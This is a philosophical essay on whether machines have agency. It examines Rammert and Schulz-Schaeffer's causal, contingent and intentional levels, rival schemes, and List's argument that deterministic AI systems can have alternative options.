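# Causal, contingent and intentional agency, and whether machines possess intentions or are only ascribed them

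## How agency came to be divided into levels

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers and sociologists have long disagreed about how much that capacity requires, and so about whether anything other than a person can have it. In 2002 the German sociologists of technology Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed three levels of agency in *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"). Causal agency, the lowest, is making a difference to a state of affairs or a course of events. Contingent agency is the ability to act otherwise. Intentional agency, the highest, is behaviour steered by beliefs, goals and intentions, or interpreted in those terms. They were replying to an older and simpler view that machines do not act at all.

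### People act, machines function

The older view placed human action in a realm of freedom and technology in a realm of necessity. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, connects the idea of human freedom with Immanuel Kant, for whom people are subject to natural forces but can still give themselves the rules they act on. He connects the idea of technical necessity with Franz Reuleaux, the nineteenth-century engineer who defined a machine by the forced movements of its parts. On this view, if a crank stops turning, either the worker has decided to stop or the crank has broken. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer summarize the division by saying that people act and machines merely function, and then dispute both claims.

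Their doubts about people come from the human sciences. Biologists since Darwin have shown how far heredity and environment constrain what people do. Psychologists as different as Freud and Skinner found unconscious drives and reactive mechanisms behind conduct that people took to be their own free choice. Sociologists from Marx to Merton argued that much of the social order was an unintended by-product of what people did. Rammert later suggested that only about five percent of everything people do would qualify as action with reflected intentions. He reports no count of his own, so the figure is best read as an illustration, but it is hard to dispute that a great deal of human activity is routine.

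The doubts about machines came from what engineers were building. The first industrial robot arms followed fixed programs. The next generation chose among stored programs to suit the situation, and by 2002 service robots were moving through busy rooms, steering around obstacles and driving to a charging station when their batteries ran low. Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on somebody's behalf, could search databases, book a trip and pay the bill without instructions for each step. Even in cars, electronic brakes no longer transmit the pressure of the driver's foot directly to the wheels. An on-board computer compares speed, weight and the friction at each wheel within hundredths of a second, and issues a different command if the original one would cause a skid.

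Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer concede that none of these machines acts the way a person does, and the evidence about human routine does not show that people lack freedom. But the two sets of observations do show an overlap, because some of what people do looks like functioning and some of what machines do no longer fits the description of a passive instrument. A vocabulary with only two terms cannot describe this overlap.

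### Action as behaviour explained by reasons

Philosophers had meanwhile worked out a more exact account of action, which does not mention machines. Its modern form goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)*, Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives the person's reason.

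The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* illustrates the account with someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. She turned on the light because she wanted to see and believed that the switch would light the room. She had no such reason for alerting the burglar, because she didn't know he was there. For Anscombe and Davidson, these are two descriptions of one event, which was intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". It counts as her action because she meant to do it under at least one description. The reason has two parts, a goal and a belief about how to reach it, which work like the premises of an argument with the action as its conclusion.

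Davidson added that a piece of behaviour is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. This became the standard theory. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. If a man's wish to drop a glass makes his hands shake so badly that he drops it, he has not dropped it intentionally. Many later philosophers, notably Michael Bratman, hold that intentions are more than combinations of desire and belief because they have a distinct role in planning. These philosophers still link acting intentionally to acting for reasons.

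Classical sociology set a similar standard. Max Weber, quoted in Schrape's *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (2025), counted human behaviour as action in so far as the individual attaches a subjective meaning to it. By either standard, a thing without beliefs, desires or meanings does not act, whatever effects it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a much looser usage, in which things act on each other whenever one causes a change in another, so that agency is almost everywhere. Philosophers have distinguished levels between these two usages. The encyclopedia's discussion of action separates involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the self-conscious action of autonomous people. Sociologists thus extended the grading of agency to artefacts but did not invent it.

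The terms "intention" and "intentionality" are often confused. An intention is a commitment to do something, such as my intention to take an umbrella. Intentionality, as philosophers use the word, is the much wider property of being about something. My belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather, even if I have no plans. Fears, hopes and memories have it too. Intentions require intentionality, since nobody can intend to take an umbrella without some state of mind that is about umbrellas. So a critic who denies that a machine's internal states are about anything is also denying that the machine has intentions. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer call their top level "intentionality", but they mean all the words, such as "believes", "wants" and "intends", that people use to explain or control behaviour.

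### Giddens's three features and Latour's one

The three levels draw on the work of two sociologists, one who slightly weakened the link between action and intention and another who removed it entirely.

The British theorist Anthony Giddens was the more cautious of the two. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he rejects the idea that behaviour is action only if it is intended. Suppose a practical joker balances a cup on its saucer so that it will tip when lifted, and the next person picks it up and spills the coffee. The joker intended the spill, but the victim did the spilling, without meaning to. Giddens concludes that agency depends on people's capability of doing things, whatever they intended. He even rejects Anscombe and Davidson's milder requirement that an action be intentional under some description.

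Giddens describes agency by three features instead of by intention. An agent can "make a difference" to a state of affairs or course of events, and stops being an agent if it loses that power. An agent could have acted differently at any point in a stretch of conduct. And agents can usually explain most of what they do if asked. He adds that people seldom ask unless something puzzling has happened, because most knowledge of how to carry on in daily life is tacit.

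Giddens meant these as features of a single agent. For him, being able to act otherwise means being able to intervene in the world or hold back, with some effect on what happens, so the power to make a difference and the power to do otherwise go together. Someone whom circumstances leave with "no choice" is still acting, unlike someone who blinks when an object moves close to the eye. As for explanation, Giddens writes in his introduction that human agents can understand what they do while they do it, and that this capacity is an inherent aspect of what they do. He barely discusses machines, and comes closest when he remarks that the "coded programmes" found in nature are distant from the cognitive skills of human agents.

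Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who helped found actor-network theory, went much further. The theory describes people and things in the same terms, and Latour's best-known illustration of it is the automatic door-closer. Public buildings once paid porters to shut the door behind visitors. A mechanical closer does this more cheaply, but it also changes how visitors behave, since they have to get through before the spring shuts the door. Latour suggested judging what a thing contributes by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without speed bumps, for example, a police officer might have to slow drivers down. Similarly, hoteliers attach heavy weights to room keys to get guests to hand the keys in, where a polite request had failed. In 2005 Latour defined an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference".

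This is close to Giddens's first feature word for word, without the other two. In its favour, observers often apply the same standard to people. When a clerk follows a routine, we count the clerk as acting without checking for deliberation. The definition also drew sociologists' attention to how much of social life depends on equipment, which Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer think is the real reason for its success. Its weakness is that it makes no principled distinction between contributors. Kirchhoff, in *Material Agency*, calls Latour's position the "strong" view of material agency because it puts a person and a technology that together produce an activity on a par in producing it. Kirchhoff prefers a "weak" view, on which things do transform what people do, but the living human body makes a special contribution that no artefact can replace.

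### Three features become three levels

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer object to Latour on different grounds. They accept that door-closers and speed bumps have effects, and will call this agency in a weak sense. But they argue that delegating an effect to a device does not enable it to plan, weigh alternatives, pursue aims or understand what is going on. A researcher with only this weak concept cannot distinguish a key weight from the simplest software that reacts to its surroundings, or say whether robots are becoming more capable of action than older machines were. In 2008 Rammert called this a "flattened concept of agency".

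To restore the distinction between levels of agency, they separated the features that Giddens had combined. The first level requires only making a difference. The second also requires being able to act otherwise, and the third adds a requirement to do with intentions. They acknowledge that this goes against what Giddens meant, but argue that he ran into difficulties by treating all three features as aspects of a single concept, notably over whether action must always have an intentional side, which he denied. They argue that these difficulties disappear once we accept that not every feature matters in every situation where behaviour counts as action.

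Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer follow Giddens less closely than they appear to, at both the lowest and the top level. For Giddens, something that makes a difference but could never have done otherwise is not an agent, so a speed bump would fail his test. Their lowest level is Latour's concept in Giddens's words. At the top level, Giddens asked whether agents can explain themselves, whereas Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask whether intentional vocabulary plays a part in controlling the behaviour "and/or" in interpreting it, and someone else may do all the interpreting.

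Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer rebuilt the concept of agency for a methodological reason. If sociologists reserve the word "action" for conscious human subjects, then machines do not act, and no observation of any machine could show otherwise. The example they give is Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who studied which human actions machines can imitate. Collins and Kusch assumed that machines can only behave, so their research could not have found that machines act in the full sense. Theories that require the researcher to describe artefacts as actors also decide the question in advance, but with the opposite answer. A usable definition should leave open whether a given machine acts, and at what level, so that researchers can find out by observation.

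For the two lower levels this works fairly well. Cars slow down at a speed bump whatever anyone calls it, and an engineer can vary a machine's circumstances and record whether its behaviour changes. The neutrality is more doubtful at the top level, where the "and/or" allows two readings. If a machine qualifies whenever people interpret it through beliefs and goals, then a chess program whose users say it wants to win already qualifies, and there is little left to investigate except how they interpret it. If the beliefs and goals must instead be inside the machine and help produce its behaviour, the chess program may not qualify, and we need some way of finding out what happens inside it.

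The two readings correspond to a distinction that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer draw between agency as a result of ascription and agency as an observable property. A capacity is ascribed when a system counts as having it because observers describe or treat the system that way, and possessed when the system has it through its own organisation, whatever observers say. Most defenders of the standard theory of action require possession, holding that talk of beliefs and desires is appropriate only where the right internal states exist, with the right contents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds instead that such talk is appropriate when it successfully predicts what the system does. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer claim that ascription is fundamentally what makes all action, including human action, what it is, but also that certain programs of their day really did possess a limited capacity for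 intentional action. Their definition does not settle whether a machine can possess the third level of agency or only be ascribed it, and whether their two claims are compatible depends on the answer.

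## The three levels and the test for each

### Criteria and degrees

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer define the levels from the bottom up, and each level adds a requirement. Within each level there are also degrees:

| Level | Criterion | Lowest degree | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Makes a difference to a state of affairs | A brief disturbance | A lasting change in how people act |
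| Contingent | Could have acted otherwise | Choosing among a few preset options | Generating its own options |
| Intentional | An intentional vocabulary steers and/or interprets the behaviour | Observers ascribe simple dispositions | A complex intentional vocabulary controls and coordinates the behaviour |

The degree of causal agency depends largely on how hard an effect is to undo. A driver can move a traffic cone out of the way, but a concrete speed bump slows every car until somebody digs it up. Latour had this in mind when he called technology "society made durable".

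Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer place an official who follows a formal procedure and a program with "if" and "else" branches at the low end of contingent agency. The high end includes software that learns and people in modern societies who work out their own way of life. In 2002 their list of such software included neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, which produce variations on a solution and keep the best ones. The list is too generous, because using one of these techniques does not by itself place a program at the high end. For example, a neural network that reads handwritten postcodes can only classify each character as one of ten digits.

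Being able to act otherwise involves two abilities. The first is responding to new circumstances instead of carrying on regardless or stopping. The chapter, published in the year euro notes and coins came into use, gives the example of a ticket machine that fails to do this because it has not yet been converted to the new currency. The second is changing one's own behaviour so that others cannot easily predict it. Computer game designers wanted this unpredictability, and by 2002 players of the shooting game *Counter-Strike* could hardly tell whether an opponent was a program or a person. A system can have one ability without the other; a thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature but is entirely predictable.

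The level that matters depends on the situation, so researchers do not have to apply all three tests every time. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer add that where people judge human behaviour mainly by its effects, they should not hold machines to a higher standard.

### The bank clerk and the cash machine

In the standard example, a bank customer wants 500 euros, and either a clerk or a cash machine counts out the notes and hands them over. The effect is the same either way. Someone who receives a bank transfer usually can't tell which steps were done by staff and which by the bank's computers, and has no reason to care.

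Now suppose the customer changes their mind and asks for less money, all in small notes. We expect the clerk to manage this, which shows contingent agency. The cash machine, as Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe it, doesn't show contingent agency because it continues with its program whatever the customer now wants.

This works as a test because one thing changes and the observer watches what happens, but the result depends heavily on which thing changes. A cash machine in 2002 could refuse a card after a wrong PIN and offer a choice of amounts, so it was selecting among preset options, the lowest degree of contingent agency by the chapter's definition. It couldn't handle a request that its designers had not provided for at that point in the transaction. By 2008 Rammert was describing cash machines that checked the customer's identity and credit, varied the number of notes, signalled misuse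 and broke off the transaction. So saying that a machine can act otherwise makes little sense unless we also say what it is responding to.

### Five cases

A speed bump has only causal agency. The degree of that agency is fairly high because its effect lasts for years. But it slows an ambulance just as it slows a speeding driver, and it acts the same way however the traffic changes.

A thermostat is a borderline case. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, which looks like the simplest kind of choice between preset options. In a footnote, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish things whose behaviour only has effects in a situation, such as door-closers, from things whose behaviour also arises out of the situation, such as even the simplest reactive software. By that standard, the thermostat ranks above the speed bump. In 2008, however, Rammert suggested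 that the language of mechanical operation is probably enough for devices that merely have feedback. It seems reasonable to place the thermostat at the very bottom of contingent agency, provided that a fixed response to a changed input counts as acting otherwise.

Contingent agency is less doubtful in a chess program. Its reply depends on the opponent's move, and most opponents cannot foresee it. The rules limit its options, but it may still find a plan that nobody has tried. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer held in 2002 that a chess program cannot have the will to win, but that people can interpret it as if an intentional structure drove all its operations in one direction. The program therefore has intentional agency by interpretation. Whether it also has intentional agency by steering depends on whether something inside it functions as a goal.

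The clerk who counts out notes while thinking about lunch is acting from habit. The behaviour is effective, but the clerk is not comparing alternatives or reflecting on anything. Rammert treats such routine as a lower level of agency, from which people can move up as soon as something goes wrong. The levels thus apply to stretches of behaviour, not kinds of being, so a human act can rank below a machine's. For example, while the clerk hands over notes out of habit, the machine in the lobby is checking a card against a credit limit and selecting which notes to pay out.

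I think the comparison holds only on a narrow reading.

 

The clerk has the capacity to act otherwise even when not using it, so anyone who compares capacities will still rank the clerk higher. If asked why they are counting out notes, the clerk can also readily answer that the customer wants the money and this is the job. Rammert accepts that people could explain much of their routine behaviour in this way, although some routines lack even a practical reason. The clerk's habitual act is therefore intentional by Anscombe and Davidson's standard. It ranks low only if intentional agency requires conscious deliberation to steer the behaviour at the time.

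The last case is a present-day AI agent that books a trip. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the current type as a large general-purpose model with added components for reasoning, memory and tool use. Suppose a user asks such an agent to get her to Lisbon by Thursday noon for under 300 euros. Its actions range from a search, which changes almost nothing, to the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. If the flight sells out, the agent can try a neighbouring airport or a night train, even if nobody listed these options in advance. This puts it fairly high in the range of contingent agency.

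The agent easily qualifies for intentional agency by interpretation, since users naturally say that it is trying to find a cheap flight. The case for steering is also stronger than with a traditional chess program, because the user states the goal in ordinary intentional language, the agent may write out a plan in similar language, and that text feeds into its next steps. Researchers still have to examine the model to find out whether these words guide its behaviour.

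### Steering and interpreting

The German phrase for the third criterion is "Steuerung und/oder Deutung", steering and/or interpretation, so either is enough to meet it. We check for steering by looking at the machine's program, its internal states and how they lead to what it does, and for interpretation by looking at what observers say and how they treat the machine.

The degrees mix the two less obviously. As causal agency increases, effects last longer, and as contingent agency increases, options become less fixed. But the scale for intentional agency starts with what observers do and ends with how the machine is built. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer say that the degree depends on how far the agency rests on other people's ascriptions and how far intentional vocabulary underlies the control of the behaviour. They add that in an extreme case, such as a trial, an ascription may reveal more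 about the agency of the people making it than about the agency of its target.

The number of intentions people ascribe to a machine can vary independently of the goals built into it. A toy dog with large eyes and a single motor may attract many ascriptions, while a warehouse program with explicit goals in its code may attract none. A single scale therefore cannot rank the two machines. The chapter calls its remarks on degrees cursory and in need of further work, which they need most on this point.

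The chapter first introduces the level with Giddens's test of whether actors can explain their conduct. That test caused little trouble when only people could do so. A language model can now fluently explain what it has just done, and it would pass the test even if its explanation had nothing to do with what produced the behaviour.

The "or" is useful in sociology because it lets a researcher follow the same vocabulary from users' conversation into engineers' code, notably in BDI agents, whose designers define the control states as beliefs, desires and intentions. Rammert kept the "or" in 2008, when he wrote of "control or interpretation". But it also means that we can't learn anything definite about a machine from the statement "this machine has intentional agency" until the speaker adds whether it has that agency by steering or by interpretation.

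Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert returned to their concept of graded action in *Technik, Handeln und Praxis* (2019). Schrape, citing a 2023 version of the argument, reports that they now give more weight to the shared cultural patterns behind human intentions. People often follow ready-made definitions of a situation and scripts for how to act in it. If such patterns can guide people, the two sociologists see no compelling reason why similar ones could not guide machines in a "technically objectified form". This argument relies on steering, because the pattern must be in the machine and direct what it does.

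Schrape, who distinguishes five levels of agency, replies that shared patterns do not explain everything people do. John Boyd Dunlop, for example, developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after years of working with rubber as a veterinarian. But Dunlop's invention is primarily a case of devising an option nobody had offered him, which the original scheme already places at the top of contingent agency. It does not show that his intentions differed in kind from those of someone who follows a script.

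### The flight to Tenerife

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer regard it as a simplification to assign each action to one person or thing, as we have done so far. They ask who flies the tourists to Tenerife. It is equally correct to say that the pilot, the airline or the tour operator does. We can also say that the aircraft flies the tourists, that the engines fly the aircraft, or that the autopilot flies it during the landing. The statements about equipment make little sense separately, since none of these devices would do its part alone, but together they describe contributions to a single activity.

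Rammert later sorted the contributors into people, machines and programs. The people include the pilots, the flight controllers and the staff who sell the tickets. The machines include the engines, rudders and radar, and the programs include the autopilot, the navigation system and the reservation software. Even among the people, he finds several possible units of action: an individual, a team, a scattered group dividing the work, and the airline as a collective actor that plans the route and the departure. He concludes that the proper unit is the whole combination of people, machines and programs.

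The three levels help separate these contributions. The engines and rudders have causal agency, though Rammert concedes that calling it agency explains little. The autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction, which is contingent agency. Autopilots still hand control back to the crew in some situations, for example when sensor readings are unreliable, so Schrape's claim that today's autopilots can respond to any conceivable environmental condition is too strong. The pilot intends to reach Tenerife, which is intentional agency. The airline also has a plan, although philosophers dispute whether a company has intentions of its own.

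Much of this division of labour is observable. An investigator can establish whether the pilot could have interrupted an automated sequence, or whether the software could have corrected the pilot's mistake. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point out that accidents already lead to such analyses, through flight recorders and damages suits, and that courts distribute responsibility much more finely than the usual split between human error and technical failure. Rammert adds that automatic landing systems sometimes restrict what the pilot can do.

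The example is a convincing argument against looking only at the pilot. It does not show that all the contributions are of the same kind, or that the combination has an intention in addition to those of the people and the company. We also cannot tell from the length of the list who contributed most. For that we would have to know what would have happened if one contributor had failed or behaved differently.

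### A separate scale for technical objects

In the same 2008 paper Rammert proposes another scale, which is easy to confuse with the three levels because he calls its steps "levels of agency" too. It ranks only technical objects, according to how they perform. He illustrates it with a brake, which can belong on any step depending on how engineers build it:

| Step | What the object does | Example | As a brake |
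|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer | A simple mechanical brake |
| Semi-active | Performs one aspect of the action itself | Record player | A brake with a small motor |
| Re-active | Adjusts through feedback | Adaptive heating system | A brake connected to a measuring instrument |
| Pro-active | Starts its own activity | Car stabilization | A high-speed train's brake that monitors conditions and starts braking |
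| Co-operative | Coordinates several active parts | Mobile robots | Brakes at different wheels that communicate |

This scale does not measure beliefs or goals, so a group of co-operating robots could be at the top of it and still have no more than contingent agency. Rammert argues that the word "agency" adds nothing when applied to passive and semi-active objects, and perhaps nothing when applied to re-active ones. This is in tension with granting causal agency to speed bumps, but it doesn't contradict it, because a description can be correct without being informative. Together, the two positions suggest that the lowest of the three levels serves mainly as a baseline for the others.

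### Whether the levels form a single ladder

The levels are cumulative by definition, since contingent and intentional agency each add criteria to those of the level below. If interpretation were sufficient by itself, a jammed door that people call stubborn would have intentional agency. The cumulative definition excludes the door because it cannot act otherwise.

The capacities may not depend on each other in this way. John Locke imagined a man who stays in a room because he enjoys the company, unaware that someone has locked the door. He stays on purpose, although he could not have left. One can defend the cumulative order by pointing out that he could still have decided to leave and tried the handle. But then intentional agency requires the ability to decide or try differently, not the ability to bring about a different result.

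The criteria also differ in kind, since the first two concern what something does and the third concerns how words are used. A third criterion more like the first two would require a system to represent a goal and adjust its behaviour to reach it. An investigator could test for this by changing the goal, or blocking the usual route to it, and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer avoid a definition of this sort because they want to study how people use intentional concepts in practice. Their choice is much less helpful for finding out whether a particular machine has a goal, because observers may start to describe the machine differently even though it has not changed.

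### Rival schemes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, rather than on a single scale, and combine the grades into an "agentic profile". Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it on a six-step scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. A booking agent that does most of the work but asks its user to make the critical decisions has "intermediate autonomy". Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on where it acts. A system with minor effects in the physical world receives the same grade as one with intermediate effects that pass through people.

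Separate grades can record combinations of properties that a single ranking cannot. For example, AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, pursued a difficult goal with great success but could do nothing else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set a higher minimum for agency than the three-level scheme does. They do not count something as an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot affect its environment, which rules out a speed bump.

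They do not require human-like mental states. A robot can cross a room, they write, without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. They grade the complexity of goals, from the direct pursuit of a single goal to the unbounded generation of new ones, and suggest the number of steps in a task as one approximate measure. This is easier to apply than a criterion about vocabulary. But it measures what a system can accomplish and does not establish whether the goal is represented inside the system or only in people's descriptions of its behaviour.

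In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) asks what type of agency a system has, not how much. Agency may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation's legal agency is conventional, because a company can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but its moral agency is contested. Both kinds of agency are controversial for a single AI system, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the conditions for moral agency.

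This typology does not distinguish a cash machine from an AI agent, since both are individual and non-human. It is more useful for questions that the three levels leave out, such as who is bound by the purchase when a booking agent buys the wrong ticket. Fourie describes legal agency as the ability of a legal person to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through intentional or unintentional actions. Moral agency, on this account, depends on intention. A legislature could therefore give an AI system some form of legal agency without deciding whether it has intentions, but establishing its moral agency would require settling that question.

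## Whether a programmed machine can act otherwise

Testing a machine for contingent agency means finding out whether it could have acted otherwise. This seems easier than testing for intentional agency, but it is hard to see what else a computer could have done when the same program run on the same data normally produces the same result every time.

### Three meanings of "otherwise"

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer count two things as acting otherwise: responding to new circumstances and being hard for others to predict. A fully deterministic machine can do the first, which requires only that it would have acted differently in different circumstances.

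Whether a machine is unpredictable depends partly on who is trying to predict it. A chess program's moves may baffle a beginner but be predictable to someone who has a copy of the program. Interaction between programs can also cause unpredictability. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point out that software agents may each have unambiguous instructions, but the order in which they carry them out depends on how they interact. The overall result may be impossible to foresee even though every agent follows its instructions.

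Giddens's phrase "could have acted differently" suggests that the agent could have done something else in the very same circumstances, which is stronger than either ability. The philosopher Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, defends this reading against a conditional one, on which people can do otherwise if they would succeed by trying. He thinks the conditional reading is too weak. Someone with a deep obsession may be unable even to try to do anything else, and it could still be true that they would succeed if they tried. Similarly, if a lift's program can never issue the command to stop at the fourth floor, we would not normally say that the lift can stop there, even though its brakes would work if the command came.

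### The argument from the code

The objection that machines have no options concerns the stronger reading. At any moment, a computer's program, memory contents and input, including any random numbers, allow exactly one next step. A flowchart shows many branches because it describes all possible runs, but each run follows a single path. The program would have taken the other branches from a different starting point. On this view, a machine's options exist only in our description of it. Learning makes no difference, because the training data and the learning rule determine how the program changes.

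Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, applies this argument to chatbots. He holds that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems receive their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. ChatGPT can answer the same question in different ways only because its developers deliberately built in randomness, so Rehak does not count this variation as evidence of independent agency.

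The randomness comes from a step called sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the software always took the most likely one instead, the same prompt would in principle produce the same answer every time. The random numbers usually come from a formula, so an engineer who knows the formula's starting value can in principle reproduce a sampled answer.

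Rehak is right that randomness alone is not choice, even if the source is truly random. Jeppsson, in a review of a paper on List's theory, imagines deciding to take up jogging and reaching for her running shoes, but then binge-watching a show because of a random event in her brain. She finds herself in front of the television with no idea why. Her behaviour could have gone either way, but she did not choose the show. Philosophers call this the luck problem.

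However, an AI agent's flexibility does not depend on sampling. With the random draw switched off, the agent booking a trip to Lisbon can still look for a night train if the flight sells out, because the text it is working from now includes the news that the flight is full. Sampling mainly adds variation among responses to the same text. So Rehak's point about randomness does not count against the first of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's abilities. Rehak also requires conscious decision and responsibility, which go well beyond contingent agency, so a machine could fall short of his standard and still qualify for the second level.

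### List's reply

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an AI system can have alternatives in the stronger sense even if it runs on deterministic algorithms. Alternative possibilities are one of his three conditions for free will, along with intentional agency and causal control over one's actions.

List rejects an unstated premise in the case against free will. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future sequence of events. To conclude that an agent has only one course of action, we must also assume that if only one sequence of events is physically possible, then only one action is possible for the agent. List calls this the linking assumption.

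He rejects it because theories of agents describe the world more coarsely than physics does. A psychologist might say that somebody has made an appointment and wants to keep it. Countless arrangements of particles fit that description, and they need not all develop in the same way. List (2023) argues in *Agential possibilities* that each level of explanation has its own notion of possibility. What is possible for an agent depends on our best theory of agents, as what is possible in economics depends on economic theory. The options belong to the agent as a whole rather than to the hardware, just as we say that a person, rather than a brain, chooses.

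### A toy case

Suppose the booking agent can be in any of three machine states, each of which always leads to the same next state. Nothing that happened earlier distinguishes the three at the level of the agent.

| Machine state | Description of the agent | Fixed next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has found a suitable flight and a suitable night train, and has booked neither | Books the flight |
| 2 | The same | Books the train |
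| 3 | The same | Asks the user which she prefers |

The three states differ only in details that the description omits, such as the next number the random formula will produce. Booking the train is impossible if we know that the machine is in state 1, but if we know only the agent's description, all three next steps are possible, because each follows from some machine state that fits the description.

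List defines determinism in terms of histories, which are complete sequences of states over time. A system is deterministic if any two possible histories that are identical up to some moment remain identical afterwards. In the table, the machine-level histories never branch, but the agent-level histories begin in the same state and then diverge. The same system is therefore deterministic at the machine level and indeterministic at the agent level. List's own diagram has more states and covers five moments, but it works in the same way.

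In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's model is formally consistent but argue that it falls short philosophically. It remains open whether the model's branches are really options.

The obvious reply is that the actual machine is in state 1, so it was never going to book the train, and the fact that a machine in state 2 would have done so seems irrelevant. This is a version of the consequence argument. As Sekatskaya (2024) summarizes it in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, nobody can change the past or the laws of nature, and under determinism these leave only one future. Likewise, the booking agent cannot change its code or the state it was in a moment ago. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, tries to refute List from assumptions to which he says List is committed. He uses them to build a probabilistic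 model in which physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

List can answer that "state 1" is not a term in any theory of agents, so we should not hold it fixed when we ask what an agent can do. This is easier to accept for people than for computers, because nobody can restore a person's brain to an earlier physical state. But an engineer can save a computer's state 1 and restart the machine from it repeatedly, and it will book the flight each time.

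Another weakness of the toy case is that the description of the agent omits, by construction, whatever separates state 1 from state 2, so that difference cannot be one of the agent's reasons. If the difference is the next random number, the agent books the flight by luck, just as a chatbot produces one wording rather than another. Sekatskaya, in a review of the paper that Jeppsson also discusses, agrees that indeterminism at the higher level is not enough for control on its own. List does not claim that it is, because he has a separate condition for control, but this means that branching is at most one ingredient of choice.

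### Whether the options depend on the describer

The number of branches depends on how much the description includes. If we add the next random number to the description of the booking agent, the branches disappear. If we say only that the agent is switched on, there are many more. Branches also occur where nothing has options to choose from. For example, a cloudy morning may or may not lead to rain.

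List responds that the relevant level is the one at which our best explanations of the system work, so we are not free to choose any level we like. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* he compares free will with weather, markets and economies, which we regard as real although they do not appear in fundamental physics. In Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real* he acknowledges that some people would attribute the higher-level indeterminism to our ignorance of the detailed state, but he regards the indeterminism as real.

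The comparison with markets is a good argument that higher-level patterns are real, but a weaker one for higher-level openness. Weather is real, yet a forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance of rain may simply lack information about the atmosphere. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles thinks philosophers underrate the strategy of distinguishing between kinds of possibility, but still calls List's agent-level version of it "questionable".

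For List, the booking agent differs from the cloud in the kind of explanation we need. When we explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, we assume that the agent faces several options, evaluates them against its goals and picks one on that basis. List adds that such explanations usually involve a contrast. When people ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, for example, they have the alternative of its stopping in mind. Explaining behaviour intentionally therefore presupposes that the agent has alternatives.

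Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's three-level scheme puts contingent agency below intentional agency, so a machine can have the first without the second. List's account makes this ordering awkward, because it counts a system's branches as options only if we have good reason to regard the system as an intentional agent. If intentional agency is merely ascribed, then the options are too, and contingent agency already depends on ascription. List avoids this result by treating the success of an intentional explanation as evidence of a real capacity, rather than as what makes the capacity exist.

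The problem arises only on the stronger reading of "otherwise". An engineer who changes a machine's input and records what it does needs no intentional vocabulary. She must decide which changes to try and which differences in behaviour matter, but the machine's response does not depend on how she describes it.

### The thermostat and the chess computer

A thermostat responds to changes in temperature, so it just barely has contingent agency in the weaker sense, but it has no options in List's sense. Given a description such as "the room is at 18 degrees and the target is 20", a working thermostat can only turn on the heating. More generally, List thinks we should credit a system with choice only if regarding it as an agent is clearly better than the alternative. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because we can explain it perfectly well as a mechanical device.

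List reaches the same verdict on a chess computer, which we can describe as choosing the move that scores best on some objective function. We can also describe it, without mentioning choice, as a system that moves from each position to exactly one next position by a fixed rule. The verdict is less convincing here because we may well have to refer to the objective function to state the rule, since there are far too many positions to list each one with its reply. List concedes in a footnote that one might then argue that we are still using the language of choice.

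List would accept that an AI system has choices if it were so complex that explaining it without intentions was practically infeasible. But feasibility depends on the explainer's knowledge and tools. Researchers might one day find a manageable mechanical explanation of a model that today we can understand only through its goals. It would be odd to say that their discovery took away the model's options. List can say instead that the model never had those options and that we had misread the evidence, but then any verdict on a present-day model is provisional.

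### Applying the same test to people

If physics is deterministic, the state of a person's brain and surroundings also allows only one future. Physicists have not settled whether it is deterministic, since the standard Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics involves true randomness, while "hidden variables" interpretations are deterministic. Randomness would not give people more control. If a quantum event in my brain tips me towards coffee instead of tea, I am in the same position as Jeppsson's jogger.

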